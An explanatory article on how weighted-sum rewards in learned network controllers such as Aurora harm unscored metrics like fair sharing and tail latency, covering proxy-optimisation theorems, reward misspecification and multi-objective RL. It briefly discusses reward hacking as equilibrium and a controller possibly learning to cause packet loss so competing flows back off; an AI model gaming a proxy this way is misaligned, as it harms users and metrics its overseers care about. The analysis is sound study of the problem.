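# Unscored side effects of summed rewards in learned network controllers

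## How a learned network controller is scored

A network controller is a program that repeatedly sets something in a communication network, such as how fast a computer sends data, how much radio capacity a group of phones gets or which server takes the next job. Engineers have long written these programs by hand. Researchers now also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to increase it. In networking, the reward is often a weighted sum of a few measurements such as throughput (data delivered per second), delay and packet loss. Combining several aims into one number is called scalarisation, and doing so with a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation.

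The quantities summed in the reward are scored metrics. Network users also care about other things, such as whether they get similar shares of a link or how long the slowest packets take. A quantity that matters to people but is not in the reward is an unscored metric. An unscored side effect occurs when training on the scored metrics makes an unscored one worse. Showing that the training caused the decline is the hard part, because a network can serve its users badly for reasons unrelated to what the reward omits.

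### Training a sender

Congestion control, the task of deciding how fast to send data, illustrates how the training works. A flow is a stream of packets between one sender and one receiver. Several flows usually share a bottleneck, the link whose capacity limits them all. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue, which adds delay. Once the queue is full, the link drops the excess. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender has to work out a good rate from those acknowledgements, typically without being told how many other flows there are or how they behave.

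*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) introduced Aurora, a controller trained for this task. Later studies of learned congestion control often start from it. Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each: how quickly latency is changing, the ratio of the interval's mean latency to the lowest mean seen so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The observation is a short history of these statistics. The action is a number that changes the sending rate. An action of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an action of −1 divides it by 1.025. The policy, which maps observations to actions, is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

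Training does not maximise the reward of the next interval alone. It maximises the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are successive rewards and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards have to count because sending too fast can pay at first and cost later, when the queue has filled. With γ = 0, which ignores everything after the next reward, Aurora learned no useful policy. With γ = 0.5 it eventually learned a reasonable one, and with γ = 0.99 it learned much faster. At 0.99 a reward 100 intervals away still carries 37% of its weight; at 0.5 a reward only ten intervals away carries a tenth of one per cent.

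Discounting itself departs slightly from what operators want. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management* (2025) makes this point about radio networks, whose operators care about average performance over an indefinitely long period.

Aurora was trained in a simulator with a single sender. Each simulated link had a capacity of 100 to 500 packets per second, a latency of 50 to 500 milliseconds, a queue of 2 to 2,981 packets and a random loss rate of up to 5%.

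### Aurora's reward

After each interval Aurora receives

reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the fraction of sent packets that the receiver never acknowledges. The first term pays for delivered data, the second charges for delay and the third charges for waste. The weights set exchange rates between them: one extra packet per second is worth 10 points, the same as 10 milliseconds of latency or half a percentage point of loss.

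On a link that carries 300 packets per second and has a latency of 100 milliseconds when its queue is empty, a lone sender that matches the capacity exactly receives a reward of 3000 − 100 = 2900. If it sends 330 packets per second instead, the queue fills. A full queue of 300 packets adds one second of delay, and the link drops about 9% of the packets that arrive. Throughput stays at 300, so the reward falls to roughly 3000 − 1100 − 182 = 1718. The formula works well for a lone sender because it penalizes sending faster than the link can carry.

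If two senders share the same link, still with an empty queue, and each sends 150 packets per second, both earn 1400. If one takes 200 and leaves the other 100, they earn 1900 and 900. The faster sender gains 500 points, and its reward does not account for the other's lower throughput. The total is 2800 in both cases, so adding the two rewards would not reveal the uneven split. Jay and colleagues acknowledged that Aurora might well behave unfairly, and Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, later blamed the reward for Aurora's failure to share.

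The formula also does not account for how delay is spread across intervals. It uses one latency figure per interval and subtracts one point for each millisecond. Without discounting, a controller loses 1000 points for ten intervals at 100 milliseconds, and the same for nine intervals at 50 milliseconds followed by one at 550.

### Measuring equal shares

The usual measure of sharing comes from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. For n flows with throughputs x₁ to xₙ, Jain's index is

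J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)].

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all flows get equal shares and 1/n when one of n flows gets everything. Two flows that share a link 2:1 score 3² / (2 × 5) = 0.90.

| Split between two flows | Jain's index |
|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.00 |
| 60:40 | 0.96 |
| 2:1 | 0.90 |
| 9:1 | 0.61 |
| 100:0 | 0.50 |

A high score can still reflect an unequal split. When two flows score 0.90, one has twice as much as the other. The index for two flows cannot fall below 0.5, so the score under 0.5 that *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026) describes for a two-flow contest is impossible. The meaning of a score also depends on the number of flows. If k of n flows share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n, so ten flows also score 0.90 when nine share equally and one gets nothing.

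Jain and colleagues left open what the x's should measure, and the choice can change how fair an allocation appears. In their simple model of users sharing one path, each user has a limit on how many unacknowledged packets it can have in transit. All users have the same response time whatever their limits, so the index for response time is always 1, but the index for throughput can fall to 0.75 if the largest limit is three times the smallest. Congestion control studies normally use throughputs as the x's.

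### Measuring slow packets

Tail latency is the delay of the slowest packets. It is commonly given as the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of packets do not exceed. Suppose that every packet on one link takes 20 milliseconds, while on a second link 98 of every 100 packets take 10 milliseconds and the other two take 510. The mean is 20 milliseconds on both links, so if Aurora's reward uses the mean as its latency figure, the latency penalty is 20 points for each. But the 99th percentile is 20 milliseconds on the first link and 510 on the second.

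Rare delays become common when one task has to wait for many machines. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on large web services, describes a server that typically answers in 10 milliseconds but has a 99th-percentile latency of one second. A request that needs one such server takes more than a second 1% of the time, but a request that needs answers from 100 of them takes that long 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a real Google service, the measured 99th-percentile latency was 10 milliseconds for a single server's answer and 140 milliseconds for all the answers a request needed.

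### Four faults that look alike from outside

A user whose flow is starved or whose video call freezes cannot tell why. The reward may omit the metric that suffered, give it too little weight, or measure it with a poor proxy. Or the reward may be sound, and the policy may fail in conditions it was not trained on. These problems need different fixes, and only harm to an omitted metric is literally an unscored side effect.

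*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides errors in the reward into three classes and illustrates them with road traffic. In misweighting, the reward includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative weights, for example by penalizing a traffic controller too little for acceleration and therefore for carbon emissions. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as average vehicle speed instead of average commuting time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

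Aurora's reward has no term for equal sharing. The arithmetic above shows that extending the sum to all flows would not be enough to correct this, although the omission could be called an error of scope because the formula covers one flow on a link that carries several. Pan and colleagues have no separate class for omissions, and they classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error.

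Other designers have used rewards that encourage even sharing of bandwidth. Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Iroko*, trained a central controller for data centres with a reward that subtracts the standard deviation of the bandwidth allocations, so uneven allocations lower the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) avoids the weighted sum by training each sender to hold the relative rise in its round-trip time, multiplied by the square root of its sending rate, at a fixed target. Flows with the same relative rise can all meet the target only by sending at the same rate.

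It is harder to demonstrate that a weight is too small. In a student course project, Mbrice and Liu retrained Aurora with the weight on loss raised from 2000 to 8000 and changed nothing else in the training. They then ran it against a flow controlled by CUBIC, the Linux default, which slows down when it loses packets. The original Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput, and the retrained one got 5.2 times. Raising the weight on a term already in the formula had changed the outcome, as one would expect if the original weight was too small. But each version came from a single training run, and sharing did not improve when the retrained Aurora competed with an unmodified Aurora flow. The fairness index fell from 0.90 to 0.87, with the retrained flow now getting the smaller share. The example is also not a clean case of misweighting, because the improvement against CUBIC was in sharing, which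 the reward still did not include.

*Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (Tehrani and Alsoliman, 2025) gives a clearer example of a reward based on a poor stand-in for the goal. It simulated a controller for a slice, a share of a mobile network's capacity reserved for one operator or type of service. The controller was meant to deliver at least 90% of packets within 5 milliseconds while using as little capacity as possible. A controller whose reward peaked at a mean delay of 5 milliseconds achieved a mean of 4.86 milliseconds, but only 75% of packets arrived in time. A controller with a reward based on the share of packets in time reached 89%, using about 2.5% more capacity. The comparison somewhat favors the second controller, since a stricter target for the mean would presumably have helped the first. But choosing that target would have required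 looking at the share of late packets anyway.

Mean delay can also fail as a measure of congestion. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) found that a reward based on delay alone was insufficient. Delay rises only to a certain level, after which worse congestion shows up as lost packets.

Aurora performs poorly on links with a latency of 1 millisecond, far below the 50 to 500 milliseconds it was trained on. Jay and colleagues attribute this to packet processing in their test system, which adds about a millisecond of noise that the training simulator lacked. Aurora performed better at unfamiliar bandwidths, using almost all the capacity of links of up to 128 megabits per second after training on links of at most 6.

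A learned controller that performs poorly in unusual conditions may have met those conditions in training. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for conditions in which a learned controller falls furthest behind the best of several hand-designed ones. Three learned controllers, for video streaming, congestion control and load balancing, lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance in the conditions the search found. The search ran in the controllers' training environments, so training may have covered some of these conditions.

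Hand-designed controllers can be fragile too. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, trained an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth as damagingly as possible within set limits. Two learned congestion controllers degraded by 7 and 12%, and four hand-designed ones degraded by 17 to 30%. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different controllers and one measured the distance from what was achievable while the other measured the damage done by an adversary.

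Recomputing the training reward for the period in which users suffered helps to distinguish a bad reward from a bad policy. At 1 millisecond of latency, Aurora does badly on the metrics it was trained on, which suggests that the policy is at fault. The mean-delay slice controller came close to the target set by its reward, but a quarter of its packets arrived late, which suggests that the reward is at fault.

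The cause of Aurora's treatment of other flows is less clear. Its reward omits sharing, but its training also never included a second sender, so competition for a link is unfamiliar as well as unscored. Training with competing flows and an unchanged reward would help separate the two explanations. Jay and colleagues suspected that such training could make matters worse, because Aurora might learn to cause packet loss deliberately when competing with TCP (the standard family of protocols that includes CUBIC), so that the other flow backs off and frees capacity.

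## When optimising a partial score harms what it leaves out

When a reward omits a metric, training may worsen that metric, improve it as a by-product, or leave it to chance. The pessimistic view is the best known. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to an online debate about AI, wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The quotation does not specify when this happens, but two mathematical models, one from AI research and one from the economics of employment, give conditions under which it does. Only some network metrics meet those conditions.

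### A shared resource and a partial score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by L numbers, which they call attributes. People always prefer more of each attribute, so their true utility U rises with every one. People cannot write U down in full, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. In a network, the attributes might be each user's throughput, plus delay written as a negative number so that higher is still better.

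The model represents finite resources with a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state s. C rises strictly with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses some of a shared supply. Each attribute k also has a lower bound bₖ. The machine may take any continuous path through feasible states, as long as the proxy converges to its highest feasible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 is that if the path settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

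1. Suppose some unscored attribute k is still above its lower bound at the final state.
2. Lower k slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this frees some of the shared resource.
3. Spend the freed resource on a small increase in a scored attribute j. The new state is still feasible.
4. The proxy is now higher, because it rises with j and does not depend on k. The supposed final state therefore did not maximise the proxy, which is a contradiction.

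U does not appear in the proof, so the theorem alone does not show that anyone is worse off. The argument also depends mostly on step 2, where it fails if lowering k frees nothing that j can use.

### Four attributes and a budget of 100

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last. The example fits the model only if the attributes have lower bounds of zero or above, since the square of a negative number falls as the number rises.

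With lower bounds at zero, the best state gives each attribute a value of 5. The squares add up to 100, and utility is 20. The designers in the example choose to score only ad revenue and engagement quality, so their proxy is the sum of those two. By Theorem 1, diversity and well-being end at zero. The two scored attributes share the whole budget equally, each reaching √50, or about 7.07, and utility is about 14.1. More generally, maximising the sum of J of the four attributes gives a utility of 10√J.

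| Attributes in the proxy | Final value of each scored attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

Whether a final utility of 14.1 is a loss depends on the starting point. Suppose the two scored attributes start at 1 and the two unscored ones at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. If the scored pair rises together while the unscored pair falls together, utility climbs to 20, when all four reach 5, and then drops to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so someone watching only the proxy would not see utility fall. If all four attributes instead start at 3, with most of the budget unused, utility starts at 12, and ending at 14.1 is an improvement.

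Optimising a partial score partway can therefore help, and optimising it further can undo the benefit. In a related result, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that if an agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy improves on current performance, however little information people convey about their true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) covers methods that push a language model harder towards a proxy while it is producing answers. Under fairly general conditions, as the push gets stronger, the true reward either changes in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. A network controller in training may not meet those conditions, but the possibility of a turning point is a good reason to save copies of the controller at intervals and measure the unscored metrics on each.

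Putting every attribute into the proxy removes the problem in Theorem 1, but it does not guarantee a good result. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. They show that such a proxy can drive true utility down to a given level η or below exactly when utility is at or below η somewhere on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In the recommender example, the state with 10 units of one attribute and none of the others is on the front, with a utility of 10. A badly weighted proxy of all four attributes can therefore lead to lower true utility than an evenly weighted proxy of two. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, not how likely a designer is to pick one.

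### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 is about unlimited losses. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring true utility down to u or below, if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that are affordable (C ≤ 0) and have at least that utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. A large enough move in any direction then leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
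- An unscored attribute has a low enough lower bound. How low depends on u and on the proxy.

The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, some partial proxy and some path escape the guarantee however low the bounds are.

The proof extends the exchange in Theorem 1. Because the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, it contains a state with the highest proxy value. From that state, slightly reducing an unscored attribute makes it possible to increase a scored one. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any in the set, so a machine that keeps raising the proxy must end up with utility below u. The lower bound on attributes must be low enough to allow this exchange.

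Neth objects to both conditions in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model. The lower bounds may not be low, in which case the theorem does not guarantee any loss. In the four-attribute example, the bounds of zero keep utility from ending below 10. Compactness excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly cause harm even when harm has a limit. If utility never falls below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good. Theorem 2 ignores the attributes' own lower bounds when defining compactness, and without those bounds the set of feasible states is unbounded.

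Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some unscored attribute is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If the condition holds and optimisation settles, Theorem 1 implies that the final state is worse than the starting one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The start with a utility of 16 fails it, because a state where only diversity is zero can reach 17.3, yet optimising the two-attribute proxy from that start still lowers utility.

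Actual Balance is also easier to apply to a network than compactness. An operator can ask whether any gain in the scored metrics would make up for leaving one user with no service. If no gain would, and serving that user takes capacity that could improve those metrics, then fully optimising them does harm.

### Revising the score along the way

Because people usually revise the objectives they set, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider people who can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. These options alone do not help in the worst case, because the machine could greatly reduce an unscored attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one before the first review. The best protection against that is to switch the machine off immediately, but then people gain nothing from it.

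The results improve if the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers unscored attributes only as far as it needs to in order to raise scored ones. The right proxy then depends on each attribute's sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained from a little more of attribute i, divided by the amount of resource it uses. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, valued as U values them, an efficient machine that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays close to the starting state.

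In the four-attribute example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. With the scored pair at 1 and the unscored pair at 7, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.07. Ad revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right attributes to score until all four attributes reach 5. The designers chose a good proxy but kept using it after that point.

Repeating the choice at each review produces steady improvement if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. This guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the best state is reached. To guarantee reaching the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the machine to hold all unscored attributes constant and each new proxy to pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. They also assume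 that utility has non-increasing marginal returns and that the cost function is convex.

Neth points out that this procedure requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest approach is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall and then look for a better proxy, but this is not guaranteed to reach the best state. In networks, a mobile operator can log every user's throughput, but a single sender normally cannot see what other flows receive. Neither can tell from a log how much one user's throughput matters compared with another's.

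### Paying for one task out of two

Economists worked on a similar problem long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but sees only noisy measurements, and pays a wage that rises in proportion to the measurements. If tᵢ is the effort on task i, αᵢ is the pay per measured unit and c is the worker's personal cost of effort, the worker chooses efforts so that

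αᵢ = ∂c/∂tᵢ

for every task that gets some effort. The pay for one more unit equals the cost of supplying it.

Their main example is paying teachers by test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, so the pay rate for the second task is zero. The best pay rate for test scores is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × c₁₂/c₂₂,

with a further reduction for measurement noise and the teacher's aversion to risk. B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio c₁₂/c₂₂, built from second derivatives of the cost, is how much effort the teacher withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. When the tasks compete for the teacher's time, the ratio is positive and the best bonus is smaller, possibly even negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the best bonus is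 larger than it would otherwise be.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not. The job is worthless if the contractor neglects detail entirely. Contractors in this model will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and do not mind how they divide it between the two, so they follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality shifts all their effort to punctuality, so the best bonus is zero.

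That solution is not available for a network controller trained from scratch. The controller learns nothing without a reward, and when two actions earn the same reward, nothing in its training favours the one the operator would prefer.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate the employment model for AI systems. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ) in dimension i only, with diminishing returns. People give that dimension a weight wᵢ, and the reward gives it a weight rᵢ if it is scored. The system behaves as though the weight were

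vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension, and

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the system follows the score instead of what people want. If every dimension receives some effort, the best division from the system's point of view satisfies the first-order condition

vᵢ × gᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ,

with the same μ for every dimension. Otherwise the system could gain by moving effort from a dimension with a lower return to one with a higher return.

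Wang and Huang define a distortion index, Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ, which equals 1 − λ for every unscored dimension and is higher for every scored one. They prove that unscored dimensions never receive more effort than they would under the true weights, and that total quality, as people weight it, is lower than it could have been.

The effect can be large. In one example, people value three dimensions equally, with a weight of 1 each, the effort budget is 3, λ = 0.8 and returns are gᵢ(e) = 2√e. Under the true weights, each dimension gets 1 unit of effort. If the reward scores only two of them, each with a weight of 1, the first-order condition implies that those two get 1.47 units each and the third gets 0.06.

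The index is less useful for predicting which scored dimensions receive too much effort, because that depends on how a dimension's index compares with those of the other dimensions. Wang and Huang state that, with the same returns in every dimension, any scored dimension with an index above 1 gets more than it should, but this is not generally true. If the two reward weights in the example are changed to 1.25 and 4, the first dimension has an index of 1.2 but receives only 0.33 units, because almost everything goes to the second. Similarly, ranking dimensions by their index predicts which gets more effort only if people value them equally.

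A controller such as Aurora is trained on its reward alone, with no other information about what people want, so its λ should be close to 1. Unscored dimensions would then receive almost no effort, much as in Theorem 1. This conclusion assumes separable production, meaning that effort in one dimension does nothing for the others. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a scored dimension can benefit a related unscored one, but they argue that the shortfall persists, though smaller, unless the relation is perfect.

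The fixed budget is also a strong assumption for a controller that is still learning. The sender described earlier wastes resources by putting 330 packets per second into a link that carries 300, so it can reduce delay and loss without giving up any throughput.

### Competing, indifferent and aligned metrics

Dividing airtime between two phones shows what happens when an unscored metric competes with a scored one. Suppose a base station can send 10 Mbps to a nearby phone if that phone gets all the airtime, and 2 Mbps to a distant phone with a weaker signal. If the nearby phone gets a fraction x of the airtime, total throughput is

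10x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 8x.

A controller that maximises the total sets x = 1. The nearby phone gets 10 Mbps and the distant phone gets nothing, so Jain's fairness index is 0.5.

The sum of the logarithms of the two throughputs, log(10x) + log(2(1 − x)), is instead largest at x = ½. The phones then get 5 and 1 Mbps, and Jain's index rises to 6²/(2 × 26) = 0.69.

| Rule | Nearby phone's airtime | Throughputs (Mbps) | Total (Mbps) | Jain's index |
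|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total throughput | 100% | 10 and 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Maximise the sum of logarithms | 50% | 5 and 1 | 6 | 0.69 |
| Equalise throughput | 17% | 1.67 and 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.00 |

The total counts each of the distant phone's megabits as much as one of the nearby phone's, but the distant phone's take five times as much airtime to deliver. The total omits how evenly the base station shares throughput. The sum of logarithms, one of several objectives that reward equality, favours the phone with less throughput because a given gain raises the logarithm of a small number more than that of a large one. In this example, maximising that sum gives the phones equal airtime but leaves their throughput unequal.

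If both phones could receive 10 Mbps, the total would be 10 Mbps however the base station divided the airtime, so the reward would not depend on the split. Step 2 in the proof of Theorem 1 fails here, because making the split less equal frees no capacity. A trained policy still has to produce some split, which may depend on accidents such as the initial settings of its neural network or the actions it tried first. Wang and Huang describe directions that do not affect a score as uncontrolled. The unscored metric drifts either up or down.

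Training the same controller several times from different random starting points would help to show whether sharing competes with the reward or only drifts because the reward does not depend on it. Competition should make sharing worse in most runs, while drift should make it better in some and worse in others. Mbrice and Liu's retraining of Aurora used one run of each version, which is not enough to tell which happened.

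Improving a scored metric can also improve an unscored one. In the simplest textbook queue, packets arrive at random, take random times to send and leave in the order they came. Their delays follow an exponential distribution, so the 99th-percentile delay is always about 4.6 times the mean (ln 100 ≈ 4.6). A controller that halves the mean delay by sending less also halves the 99th-percentile delay, even if its reward does not include the 99th percentile. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, reducing the mean and reducing the 99th percentile are complementary tasks.

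The same two metrics can be related differently when the controller sets something else, such as which packet to send next. Suppose each packet takes 10 milliseconds to send, one has already waited 90 milliseconds, and another has just arrived. Sending the older one first gives delays of 100 and 20 milliseconds, while sending the newer one first gives 110 and 10. The mean is 60 milliseconds in both cases, so a reward based on mean delay is the same for either order, even though the longest delay differs by 10 milliseconds.

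When a server can choose between requests of different lengths, reducing the mean delay can increase the longest delay. Suppose a request that needs 30 milliseconds of work has already waited 70 when three requests that need 10 milliseconds each arrive. If the server handles the long request first, the mean delay is 62.5 milliseconds and the longest is 100. If it handles the short ones first, the mean falls to 47.5 but the longest rises to 130. Training on the mean would therefore favour making the long request wait.

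The relation can change during training too. Suppose the base station in the first example starts by giving the nearby phone only 5% of the airtime. The nearby phone gets 0.5 Mbps, the other gets 1.9 Mbps, and Jain's index is 0.75. Moving airtime to the nearby phone raises both the total and the index until that phone has 17% of the airtime and the two have equal throughput. After that, the total keeps rising but the index falls. An early improvement in an unscored metric is therefore weak evidence that the metric will keep improving.

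### Floors and ceilings

Many network metrics have limits that rule out the unbounded losses in Theorem 2. Throughput cannot fall below zero, so in the airtime example, a distant phone that starts with 1 Mbps can lose at most 1 Mbps, however long training continues. But the loss in value may not be limited in the same way. The sum of logarithms falls without limit as either phone's throughput approaches zero, and a user whose phone loses that 1 Mbps has no service at all.

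Delay has no natural maximum, but a finite queue limits how long a packet can wait at a link that sends packets in order of arrival. That limit can be almost 30 seconds in Aurora's training simulator, whose ranges allow a queue of 2,981 packets on a link that carries 100 per second.

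## What a weighted sum cannot express even when every metric is in it

Adding an omitted metric to the reward does not always fix the harm caused by leaving it out. In the airtime example, the total already counted both phones' throughputs, 10x and 2(1 − x), and maximising it left the distant phone with nothing. Any weighted sum of the two is largest at x = 1 or x = 0, unless the distant phone's weight is exactly five times the nearby phone's, in which case every split scores the same. No weights make dividing the airtime score higher than both extremes. This limit comes from adding the throughputs, since the reward includes both.

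### Policies with several scores

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the metrics separate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard model, the multi-objective Markov decision process. Like the ordinary model, it has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor, but each reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. A policy's value V is therefore also a list, whose entries V₁, V₂ and so on are the policy's average discounted returns on each objective.

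One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Choosing among them requires a utility function u, which turns a policy's values on the objectives, V = (V₁, V₂, …), into one number. Linear scalarisation uses u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. Hayes and colleagues call the policies that are best for some set of weights the convex hull. These policies are all on the Pareto front, but the front can also contain policies that are not best for any set of weights.

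Suppose a base station serves two phones and must keep its antenna in one setting for a whole call. Aiming at the first phone gives throughputs of (10, 0) Mbps, aiming at the second gives (0, 10), and a wide beam gives (4, 4). With a weight of w on the first phone and 1 − w on the second, the three settings score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights select the wide beam, even though each of the other settings is worse for one of the phones.

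On a graph of the two throughputs, outcomes with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an achievable outcome. The point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so no value of w selects it. If the wide beam gave each phone 6 Mbps, its point would lie above the line between those two outcomes, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

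A designer who tunes the weights by trial and error would see the first phone's throughput jump from 0 to 10 Mbps as w passed one half, and might wrongly conclude that the antenna cannot serve both phones. Hayes and colleagues criticise such tuning because it tests only some of the possible rewards, so the first acceptable policy found may be far from the best one.

If the base station instead tosses a coin before each call to decide where to aim, each phone gets 5 Mbps on average, which beats the wide beam on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when policies can randomise, the achievable values form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no inward bends, so every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum.

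Even so, training may not find the point. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that only a mixture of the two policies at the ends of an edge can reach a point between them. With w at one half, both extremes and every mixture of them score 5, so a controller that always serves the first phone scores the same as one that tosses a fair coin.

### Fair on average or fair every time

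The coin toss gives both phones the same average, but every single call leaves one of them with nothing. Whether this counts as fair depends on when the utility function is applied. If R is the list of returns from one episode, here one call, and E stands for the average over many episodes, the two criteria are:

- **Scalarised expected returns:** u(E[R]), the utility of the average outcome.
- **Expected scalarised returns:** E[u(R)], the average utility of the outcomes.

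The table uses the lower of the two throughputs as the utility.

| Policy | Average throughputs | Equal-weight sum | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aim at the first phone | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide beam | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss before each call | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is best by the first criterion, and the wide beam is best by the second. Jain's index for the coin toss is likewise 1.00 when computed from average throughputs but 0.50 in every call. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same result, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A designer who uses a weighted sum therefore never has to choose between the criteria, and cannot use the weights to express a preference for equal treatment in each call.

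Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. An employer with flexible hours may accept some late arrivals if the commuter is usually on time, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters.

The length of an episode matters too. If the antenna could switch between phones every few milliseconds without overhead, both phones would get about 5 Mbps in every call, and the two criteria would agree. A third option is to apply a nonlinear function in each time step and add up the results. Iroko's penalty for uneven bandwidth allocations works this way. It can favour equal shares at each moment, but it also penalises rapid alternation that users might never notice.

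Tail latency raises the same question about packets. The two links in the earlier example both have a mean delay of 20 milliseconds, but the second delays 2% of its packets by 510 milliseconds. Both links meet a 100-millisecond limit on the mean, but if the limit applies to each packet, the second link breaks it 2% of the time. A sum can express the per-packet limit by subtracting a point for every late packet.

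The 99th percentile itself is harder to express, because the 99th percentile for combined traffic is not the average of the links' 99th percentiles. If each link carries half the traffic, 1% of all packets take 510 milliseconds and the other 99% take at most 20. Pooling the packets therefore gives a 99th percentile of 20 milliseconds, even though it is 510 for users of the second link.

### Objectives that favour balance

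Several nonlinear objectives give more credit for improving a low value than a high one:

- **Maximin** maximises the smallest of the Vᵢ.
- **Nash welfare** maximises the sum of logarithms from the airtime example, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the values.
- **Alpha-fairness** maximises the sum of Vᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α), with log Vᵢ as the term when α = 1.

Alpha-fairness equals the plain sum at α = 0 and Nash welfare at α = 1, and it approaches maximin as α grows. If the base station must pick one of the three settings without randomising, the wide beam scores highest for any α above about 0.24.

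Maximin gives the strongest protection to the worst-off user but takes no account of the others, so it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. Outside fairness, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the Vᵢ as one policy's results in several possible versions of the environment, so maximising the smallest Vᵢ guards against the worst case.

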